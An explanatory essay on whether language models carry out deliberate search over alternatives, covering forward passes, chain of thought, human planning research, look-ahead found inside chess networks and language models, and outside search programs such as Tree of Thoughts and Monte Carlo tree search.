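# Can language models be given deliberate search over alternatives?

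## How a language model produces an answer, and how people weigh options

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and write software by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a document. Deliberate search, an older idea from psychology and computer science, means laying out several possible courses of action, working out where each would lead, and dropping the poor ones before committing to any. People sometimes do this when a choice is hard. Researchers disagree about whether language models do it too, and about how to add it when they don't.

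The disagreement is hard to follow without understanding how a model gets from a question to an answer, and even specialists are sometimes unclear about this.

### Tokens, layers and passes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often 100,000 or more. The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and sends those numbers through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer recalculates the numbers for every token, drawing on the tokens that came before it. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

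If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens of the answer so far, a pass of the model gives the probabilities $p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. A short piece of ordinary code then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

One pass gives one token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes. A list of five possible next steps, at ten tokens each, takes at least fifty passes, though Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes a prompt that asks for such a list as producing all of it "in a single forward pass". When the model starts the fifth step, it has the first four in its input. That may be part of the reason why, as Sharon notes, such lists often vary less than separate draws do.

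The slip matters because it feeds a bad argument, namely that a model cannot deliberate since it answers in one fixed burst of computation. Only the single pass has a fixed size. An answer is already a loop, in which each token the model writes becomes input to everything after it. (Most systems also store the numbers from earlier passes, to save time, but they could recompute those from the text.)

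Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, makes use of this loop. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, reproduces a standard example: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so how many does he have now? A model can answer "11" directly, or it can first write that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. In the second case, the 6 is already in the text when the model does the addition. Lombrozo attributes the benefit to the model chaining together several short inferences, each of a kind common in its training text, instead of making one long inference that it has rarely or never met.

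The loop also lets a model correct an earlier error. When a user asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, whether 420 is 60% of 700, it began by answering no. It then wrote out 0.60 × 700 = 420 and wrote that its first answer had been a mistake, though that answer stayed in the text. Sharon calls chain of thought "fundamentally linear", with no way back from an early error, but that seems too strong given this case.

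Still, GPT-4 produced one answer and then a better one, without setting two candidates side by side. Unless someone adds it or training produces it, the loop has no step at which the model compares alternatives by the outcomes they would lead to. Some decoding programs keep several continuations going at once, a technique called beam search. But they rank the continuations by how probable the text is, so a bad plan can outrank a better one that is worded less fluently.

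### What people do

Someone choosing dinner has thousands of dishes to pick from and considers about three. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied where those three come from. In one of their nine experiments, they asked people to imagine they had just had dental surgery and must avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needs much chewing. Participants had thirty seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had crossed their minds, including those they had rejected at once, and rated each dish for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited that evening.

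Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% scored above the middle of the scale for general liking, but only 49% did for suitability, and a third scored below the middle for suitability. People were thinking of food they usually enjoy and then finding that they could not eat it. Morris and colleagues conclude that people generate options from a stored sense of what has been good in the past, which takes little effort, and then choose among them by thinking more carefully about present circumstances. People listed the dishes from memory, so they probably left out a few that they had considered only briefly.

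People typically reported two to four options. A simulation by Morris and colleagues suggests why considering so few might be sensible. They gave an artificial agent 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out the true value of an action took 1 unit, and performing an action took 25. An agent that evaluated every action could choose perfectly but had time to act only once, while an agent that relied on habit could act 41 times but chose less well. Wherever habit was an imperfect guide to the situation, agents that considered between 2 and 12 actions before each choice earned the highest total value.

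People often evaluate an option by imagining what would happen if they chose it. Lombrozo illustrates this kind of mental simulation with a row of three interlocking gears, the left one turning clockwise. When asked which way the right one turns, most people picture the gears moving and see that it also turns clockwise. A plan with several steps needs a chain of such simulations, and the number of possible chains grows fast with the number of steps. With $K$ options at each of $N$ steps there are $K^N$ sequences, so ten options at each of six steps give a million.

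Simon and Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence who also ran experiments on people, tried to explain how anyone copes with numbers like that. Their book *Human Problem Solving* describes problem solving as a search through a space of possible states of knowledge. At any moment the solver chooses which state to work from and what to do there. They tested people on the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. That leaves 362,880 ways to assign nine digits to nine letters. Trying them all at five a minute would take some fifty days, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They start with the column that has the fewest unknowns. Since D is 5, the last column gives 5 + 5, so T must be 0 with 1 to carry, which narrows the possibilities for the next column.

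Simon and Newell also found that their subjects kept working from wherever they were and returned to an earlier point only when in serious trouble. In experiments by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, chess players followed a single line of moves to a position they could judge, then went back to the actual board and started another line. Simon and Newell showed that keeping a list of promising positions and always continuing from the best one finds checkmates more efficiently. They attributed the human habit to short-term memory, which holds about seven items, too few to store such a list.

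How far ahead people look is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) inferred it from people's moves in a game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They built a program that scores positions by counting useful patterns, explores the most promising continuations first and discards weak ones. They then adjusted its settings to predict each person's moves as well as possible. The best-fitting settings implied that people looked 4 to 6 moves ahead. Inferred depth and playing strength both rose over five practice sessions. The researchers attributed 36 of the 90 rating points gained to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

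The evidence that planning depth rises with practice is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 4 to 6. The rise also appeared among 1,000 users of a phone app, and it persisted across changes to the model. The figure is higher than the players' own reports and earlier estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the later moves in such a plan are vague, and that a version of their model with a more realistic rule for when to stop thinking gives lower depths.

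Beginners seem to search much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, gave more than 1,000 people a set of 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. When participants judged how fair a game would be before playing it, the program that best matched their judgments simulated about six games, looking one step ahead at each move. A version that searched about five steps deep matched them noticeably worse. People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In the gem-collecting puzzles of *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants' first plans most resembled those of a planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzle required, at every level from one to eight.

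People often decide without comparing options. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires and found that they seldom weighed two plans against each other. An experienced commander recognized the kind of fire, thought of one action, imagined carrying it out, and gave the order if nothing went wrong. Otherwise, the commander changed the plan or thought of another. People can also compare options, but this is slow. Answering well without comparing options therefore does not by itself set a language model apart from people.

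### The parts of a search

Computer scientists break a search into parts, which are the same for people, chess programs and language models. A state is a situation the solver could be in, and its successors are the states reachable in one step. Evaluation is a judgment of how promising a state is. Control is the rule for choosing which state to extend next, which to abandon and when to stop. A goal test checks whether a state is a solution. Sharon rightly separates the goal test from evaluation, since a state can look promising before the solution is finished, and even a finished solution can be wrong.

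For a language model, a state is usually a stretch of text containing the question and the reasoning steps so far. The system's designer decides where one step ends and the next begins. A state has too many successors to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token steps, nearly all of them gibberish, so in practice the model proposes a handful.

The choice of states can matter more than the search through them. Simon and Newell ask how to pair 109 players in a knockout tournament so that it takes the fewest matches. Every arrangement takes 108, because each match eliminates one player and 108 players must be eliminated. Someone who misses this and starts comparing pairings will never finish. Simon and Newell admitted that their theory does not explain how people find the better way of seeing a problem. Four decades later, Ohlsson (2012) still judged the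 theory "seriously incomplete" for that reason.

The breadth of a search is the number of alternatives the solver considers at a step, and its depth is the number of steps ahead the solver follows them. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both measurements to compare language models with human players of four-in-a-row.

### Making 10 from 2, 3 and 5

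For example, a puzzle might be to make 10 from the numbers 2, 3 and 5, using each exactly once and any of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A state is the set of numbers still available. A step combines two of them with one operation and replaces them with the result, so every complete attempt takes two steps. The goal test is whether the only number left is 10.

Starting with 2 × 5 gives 10 at once, but it fails because the solver must still use the 3, and combining 10 and 3 gives 13, 7, 30 or 3⅓. An evaluation that measures only how close the solver is to 10 would rank this first step above every other. To see that it fails, the solver has to search to a depth of two, looking at the step after it as well.

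The solver therefore backtracks, which means going back to 2, 3 and 5 and trying something else. Suppose the next try is 2 × 3 = 6. With the 5, that can make 11, 1, 30 or 1.2, so it is another dead end. The solver backtracks again and tries 2 + 3 = 5. This leaves two fives, and 5 + 5 = 10.

The puzzle is small enough to list every possible step. If the larger number always comes first in subtraction and division, there are twelve possible first steps, each followed by one of four second steps.

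| First step | Numbers left | Add | Subtract | Multiply | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | **10** | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 − 2 = 1 | 1, 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 6, 5 | 11 | 1 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 1.5, 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.33 |
| 2 + 5 = 7 | 7, 3 | **10** | 4 | 21 | 2.33 |
| 5 − 2 = 3 | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 10, 3 | 13 | 7 | 30 | 3.33 |
| 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 | 2.5, 3 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
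| 3 + 5 = 8 | 8, 2 | **10** | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 − 3 = 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 × 5 = 15 | 15, 2 | 17 | 13 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 | 1.67, 2 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 1.2 |

Three of the 48 lines reach 10, and all three are the same sum, 2 + 3 + 5, done in a different order.

The solver above worked depth-first, following one first step to the end before trying another. A breadth-first solver would write down all twelve first steps before going on to any second steps. Depth-first search needs little memory because the solver holds only one line at a time, but it can waste a lot of effort on a bad early choice. Breadth-first search avoids that problem but must keep every open state in memory.

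In principle, a search in either order can be written down one token at a time. The depth-first search might read: "2 × 5 = 10, leaves 3; 13, 7, 30, 3⅓, no; go back; 2 × 3 = 6, leaves 5; 11, 1, 30, 1.2, no; go back; 2 + 3 = 5, leaves 5; 5 + 5 = 10, done." In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 54 small models on text like this, some of it breadth-first and some depth-first. The searches were for Countdown, a number game of which this puzzle is a tiny case.

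Two simpler methods use several attempts without a tree. In best-of-N, a program draws N independent answers from the model and keeps the one that an evaluator ranks highest. Here the evaluator can be a calculator. If a solver picked among the 48 lines at random, sixteen attempts would include a correct one about 64% of the time. Because the attempts are independent, though, several may fall into the 2 × 5 trap, while a solver who backtracks visits it only once.

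Majority voting doesn't use an evaluator. A program samples many independent answers from the model and returns the most common one. If five attempts at the tennis-ball question give 11, 11, 10, 11 and 13, the program returns 11. This works when right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do, and it fails when most attempts contain the same mistake.

### Four places to put the comparison

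Researchers have proposed four places where a language model could compare alternatives. The first is a single forward pass. Some think the model's layers already do much of this comparison there, so a good answer may need no visible search. The second is an ordinary program outside the model, which prompts the model for steps, scores them and decides which to pursue, as in the 2023 method Tree of Thoughts. The third is the model's own chain of thought, where it would be trained to propose steps, check them and backtrack. The fourth is the model's hidden states, the numbers inside its layers, where a loop would let it go over a problem several times before it writes a token.

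## The view that a single pass can already do much of the work

Some researchers think training can do for a neural network what experience did for Klein's fire commanders, and make comparing options mostly unnecessary. If the network has absorbed the results of enough good decisions, one forward pass might give the answer that a search would have reached. Chess is a good test of this idea because the strongest chess programs search, and researchers can measure how far their ratings fall without it.

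### Chess without search

Stockfish, one of those programs, chooses a move by working through huge numbers of continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network inside nearly all language models, on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates to predict the estimate directly from the position and the move. Their largest model had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

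This network reached grandmaster level in fast games against people on Lichess, with an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization cannot explain the result. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

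The network's play in effect includes a search one move deep, which qualifies the claim that it plays without search. The network rates one move at a time, so an ordinary program runs it once for each legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and then plays the highest-rated move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to output the best move in a single pass. Among their smaller networks, that version solved 65.7% of puzzles and the move-rating version solved 83.3%. Much of the difference came from the amount of training data, since a position yields only one best move but about thirty ratings.

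The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch plans from one turn to the next and risk a draw. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine, gives a cleaner comparison. In one pass, its policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Normally the engine uses those probabilities to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising continuations and returns to the ones that turn out well. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the policy network alone played very good chess, with an Elo rating of 2292, but the full engine, with 400 rounds of search per move, rated 2858. By the usual Elo formula, the engine with search would take about 96% of the points in a match between the two.

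Both networks were also trained on the results of search. One learned from Stockfish's estimates, which came from a search, and Leela's policy network learned from records of how often a tree search had visited each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a later paper on Leela, describes such a network as one that "only imitates the recorded search statistics". So a single pass can replace search on problems like those a program has already searched at length. Language models have no comparable record for most questions, because the text they learn from mostly gives people's conclusions and seldom evaluates the options those people rejected.

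### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network could in principle play this well by recognizing promising positions, without representing any future move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether Leela's policy network also represents future moves. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They tested whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on anything it has computed about h4.

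The network treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own list of numbers at every layer. This let the researchers use activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle, then on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They copied one square's numbers at one layer from the second run into the first and measured how far the probability of the puzzle's correct move fell.

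At the tenth of the network's 15 layers, patching the square where the player's next move would land cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's own square and the altered square, patching the most sensitive remaining square in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

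Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a small separate program that reads information from a network's internal numbers. It identified the player's next move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

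These results are convincing for the puzzles tested, but those puzzles were unusual. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested a network on 609 puzzles in which two different first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability near one half. Disrupting the network's processing of the square of the later move in one line often raised the probability it gave to the other line's first move.

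The network's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that hurts one line helps the other. The network could produce this effect just by scoring each line separately and favoring the higher score in the final step. But a simple search does the same thing, so if the network follows both lines to the third move, it has carried out a small search. Cruz could not determine whether it works out where the lines lead or recognizes patterns that usually win. A probe also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), another study of the same network, argues that the network's learned preferences for certain moves override its look-ahead.

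### Words chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that language models look ahead comes from rhyme. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's next line ended with "a starving rabbit". They looked at the model's features, which are patterns in its internal numbers that each stand for one concept, and found that one for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the word. Altering that feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

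Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this finding into a definition of latent planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the features for the coming noun made the models worse at choosing between "a" and "an", and amplifying those features fivefold in cases where a model had failed improved its choices.

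Couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of planning for most of the second line and picked up the rhyme near the end. Hanna and Ameisen then pushed the features at the end of the first line toward a different sound. In the larger models, this changed the rhyme to match in up to about 40% of cases. But the words before the rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. They conclude that planning improves with model size, but that even the largest model they studied rarely plans several tokens ahead.

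Size alone probably doesn't explain which models plan ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal numbers at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced those numbers with ones from a couplet that called for a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, almost never switched. They kept drawing the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break had little effect.

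Writing "an" because "accountant" is coming requires a model to look ahead, but not to consider "bookkeeper" and reject it. Neither Hanna and Ameisen nor Ma and Rui tested whether the models weigh candidate words against each other.

### How many steps fit into one pass

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps a model can carry out before it writes anything, when each step depends on the last. They used star graphs, which have a central point and several branches of equal length. The model is given the connections as a shuffled list of pairs, along with the center and the end point of one branch. It must name the first point on the path from the center to that end point.

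Suppose the pairs are 8–1, 7–3, 9–2, 4–7, 6–10, 1–7, 5–8, 4–9 and 3–6, the center is 7, and the end point is 5. Working back from 5 gives 8, then 1, then 7, so the answer is 1. This graph has three branches, each three steps long.

The model cannot find the answer by looking only near the center, because points 1, 3 and 4 each have two connections and begin branches of the same length, and the numbers are random labels. It also has to answer immediately, so it cannot work anything out in writing. Xu and colleagues left out two-step graphs because the model could take a shortcut on those by naming whatever point is paired with the end point.

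A model that guesses among $k$ branches is right $1/k$ of the time. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, the researchers converted accuracy $a$ into a skill score,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. They credited a model with a depth if its skill was reliably above zero for at least one of the five branch counts they tried (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). That is a generous standard. In the training experiments, each model practiced on graphs of one depth only.

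| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Further training | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning turned off | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Most failures in training were abrupt. The small transformer had perfect skill at three steps with up to five branches, and none at four steps. Giving it 32 layers instead of 8 did not help.

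The most interesting result is that models trained on five steps did better than guessing at six, seven and eight steps, although models trained on those depths never did. Xu and colleagues give eight as the limit, but they also report that GPT-4o managed four steps more than it had trained on, which would make the limit nine.

These models could therefore carry out a longer procedure than they could discover. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how training rewards answers. On a six-step graph, a method that follows the chain for five steps and then loses track is rewarded no more than a guess, so training cannot build the full method gradually.

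This would explain two earlier results that seemed to conflict. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reported that transformers trained to predict the next token failed completely on star graphs. Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of shallow and deep problems, and these models solved graphs needing at least 15 steps almost perfectly. In a mixture, a method that handles only the shallow problems already gets some answers right, and each extra step repeats an operation the model has already learned. Bachmann and Nagarajan also did not test the shallow depths at which Xu and colleagues saw success.

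Writing the steps down removes the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path from the end point back to the center before answering, the models solved twenty-step graphs after only 20 training updates. Each written step needs just one lookup in the list. (Looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing a token, are an attempt to get more steps without writing.)

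The exact depths deserve less weight than this general pattern. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only 100 training examples, and they acknowledge that more might have helped. At five steps, the model succeeded with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but failed with 4, which looks more like bad luck in training than a fixed limit.

Their conclusion that scale does little for depth also seems too strong, because the deepest level at which a model beats chance doesn't reflect large improvements at shallower levels. On four-step graphs, when the models had no examples to learn from, GPT-4o's skill was between 0.12 and 0.35, depending on the number of branches, while GPT-5.4's was between 0.78 and 0.88. They tested a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, and stronger models have appeared since, so seven steps may not be the limit for current models.

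Success on a star graph also does not show that a model compares options. Only one path leads back from the end point, so a model that starts there never has to choose between branches. The small transformer seems to have learned this method, since its attention concentrated on the correct path in the graphs it solved with three or more branches. The larger models' mistakes suggest the same method. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were points further along the correct branch, as if it had worked backward from the end and stopped too soon.

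### How far ahead the hidden states reach

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for plans in a model's internal activations. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from each point in its chain of thought, across 12 kinds of task. One task was to decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted, then rose above 90% when it had counted the last digit, so the model was evidently not finishing the count internally before writing it out. On easier questions, probes could predict the answer to some extent within the first few tokens, which the researchers attributed to a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan.

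How far ahead the signal reaches also depends on how much the model has already written. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two small models produce 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults. The models' internal numbers predicted the next guesses fairly well and later ones much less well. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, eventually explaining almost 80% of the variation for one model and nearly all of it for the other. Yan and colleagues think the models settle into a plan once their own text fills the context. The models always picked the most likely token, though, so some of the improvement may come from the lists starting to repeat.

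*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) is the study that bears most directly on alternatives. The researchers trained small models to find a path through a graph that contained two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model gave one of the correct paths, they checked whether its internal numbers, before it wrote anything, also held information about the other correct path.

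To measure this, they compressed the internal numbers into a short code $A$ and a path into a code $B$, and calculated the mutual information between them,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other and grows as they become more closely related. For paths of four points, models trained in the usual way held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. For paths of six points the ratio fell to 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

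So the models do keep track of an alternative that they end up not using, at least when the path is short, but this doesn't show that they compare it with the path they chose. Both correct paths lead to the goal, so a model that worked backward from the goal would find both without judging either, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that their models may work backward. None of these experiments shows a language model evaluating two options against each other within a pass. The closest result is still Cruz's, from a chess network that learned from the records of a tree search.

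## The view that an outside program should run the search

If a language model does not reliably compare options on its own, an ordinary program can run the search. The program prompts the model to propose several steps and rate them, then decides which to pursue. Supporters think this gives each part the work it does best. The model has been trained on enough text to suggest sensible steps and spot many hopeless ones, and a short piece of code can reliably keep track of hundreds of branches.

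Using an outside program to run the search requires no extra training. A designer can also change the model, the size of a step or the order of the search without changing the rest.

### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

Yao, Yu and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), taking the idea from Simon and Newell's early work. They call each step a thought. A thought has to be short enough that the model can write several different good ones, and long enough that it can judge whether the thought helps. A single token is usually too short to judge, and a whole book is too long to write well in one go. A thought is one word in a crossword and one line of arithmetic in the Game of 24.

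The Game of 24 works like the puzzle of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5, but with a target of 24 and four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought combines two numbers into one, so a complete attempt takes three thoughts.

The program first prompts GPT-4 for possible first steps, such as 4 + 9 = 13 (leaving 10, 13 and 13) and 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 6, 9 and 13). Yao and colleagues have the model write short thoughts like these in one list, because separate draws would often repeat each other. They draw longer thoughts, such as essay plans, independently.

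Next, the program prompts GPT-4 to rate each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether it can still reach 24. GPT-4 tries a few calculations before it answers. For 10, 13 and 13, it calculates that 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39, then correctly answers "impossible". The program collects three ratings for each candidate, converts them into a score and keeps the five best candidates.

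The program then repeats the procedure from those five candidates, and once more after that. From 6, 9 and 13, GPT-4 can propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. This is a breadth-first search that keeps at most five branches. The program does not return to a candidate it has dropped, so a mistaken rating of "impossible" at the first step can make it fail the puzzle.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023. GPT-4 solved 4% of them with an ordinary chain of thought. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 74% when the program kept five candidates at each step and 45% when the program kept only one.

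The 4% and 74% often quoted together compare a single attempt with a procedure that generates thousands of tokens. Yao and colleagues also reported a fairer comparison, in which they drew 100 chains of thought for each puzzle and counted it as solved if any chain was right. This gave 49%, which reduces the tree's advantage from 70 percentage points to 25. The hundred chains used about 6,700 tokens per puzzle and the tree about 5,500. Oddly, they list the tree as more expensive, at $0.74 against $0.47, even though it used fewer tokens.

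The tree still did better, even though it used only GPT-4's own ratings. Picking the right answer out of a hundred chains requires a checker, and majority voting over a hundred chains, which doesn't use one, solved only 9% of the puzzles. If each chain had an independent 4% chance of solving any given puzzle, a hundred chains would solve about 98% of them. They solved half, so GPT-4 must have been failing the same puzzles repeatedly. About 60% of its chains had already gone wrong after the first step, when the model had written little more than "4 + 9".

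Yao and colleagues also tried having one model propose the steps and another rate them. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, solved 19% of the puzzles when it did both. The score rose to 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, but only to 31% when they swapped roles. In this game, proposing good steps mattered more than rating them well.

These results are dated, since GPT-4 was not trained to write long explorations of a problem and the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, did not appear until September 2024. The game also does not require a language model. Four numbers allow at most 3,888 complete lines of arithmetic, and an ordinary program can try them all in a fraction of a second. The experiment is still useful because it shows how much a search program can improve performance when the model stays the same.

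The benefit of outside search depends on the task. A simple version raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and from 82% to 83% on questions that mainly tested general knowledge. The gain was larger on small crosswords, where the program searched depth-first, filling in one word at a time and backtracking when GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had become impossible. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 16% for a chain of thought. A version that could overwrite earlier words but not backtrack got 20%.

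### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts rates each candidate once and never revises the rating. Monte Carlo tree search, which the chess engine Leela uses, keeps updating its estimates as it explores where each option leads. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 for programs that play Go, and it later became a central part of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the version for language models has no opponent, so the program only looks for a good sequence of steps.

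The search repeats a cycle of four stages. The first is selection. Starting from the question, the program moves down the tree and at each state $s$ chooses the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward that followed the program's earlier choices of $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of times it has visited the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it chose $a$ there. The first term favors options that have done well. The second favors options the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the program tries them more. The constant $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. The rule is usually called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees.

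Suppose the program has visited a state ten times and has three options there.

| Option | Times tried | Average reward | Score if $w = 1$ | Score if $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.6 | 1.17 | **0.66** |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.61 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | **1.72** | 0.35 |

With $w = 1$, the program tries C next, even though C has the worst record, because a single attempt is weak evidence of how good C is. With $w = 0.1$, it stays with A.

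Expansion begins when selection reaches a state with no recorded next steps. The program prompts the model for several next steps and adds them to the tree. In the third stage, evaluation, the program estimates how good a new state is. It can have the model continue to a final answer and score that answer, or it can have the model or a second trained network rate the unfinished work.

The last stage carries the result back up the path. Every step that led to the new state gets a new average,

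$$V_{\text{new}} = \frac{V_{\text{old}}\,(N-1) + r}{N},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $N$ is the number of visits, including this one. If option C now leads to a correct answer worth 1, its average rises from 0.2 to (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and the program will probably return to it. After a set number of cycles, the program stops and picks a path, for example the one that earned the highest reward.

A search has to return to earlier states repeatedly. This is easy with text, because the program only has to paste the earlier text back into the prompt, but hard for a robot that has already moved something. Searching over text can be slow, however, because each step of a language model's reasoning may take dozens of forward passes through a large network, while a Go program can play out a position in very little time.

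### Simulated outcomes and real ones

In the Game of 24, a line of arithmetic shows which numbers are left. In other tasks, the result of a step is often less obvious, so Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, added a separate prompt to predict it. Their method, Reasoning via Planning, uses one language model both to propose or rank actions and to describe the situation each action would produce. Monte Carlo tree search then runs on these predicted situations.

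They tested it on Blocksworld, in which a planner must rearrange a few blocks into given stacks. At each state, the program scored every possible move by the probability the model gave it and by how many of the goal's conditions the model predicted would hold afterward. With this search, LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, solved 64% of problems on average across those that took two, four or six moves. With an ordinary chain of thought, it solved almost none. Its success rate with search was a third higher than GPT-4's with a chain of thought.

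Some of this gain came from the surrounding program, not the search. The program listed the legal moves at every state, so LLaMA could not propose an illegal one, and the count of goal conditions measured how close the search was to the goal. A model writing a chain of thought had neither kind of help.

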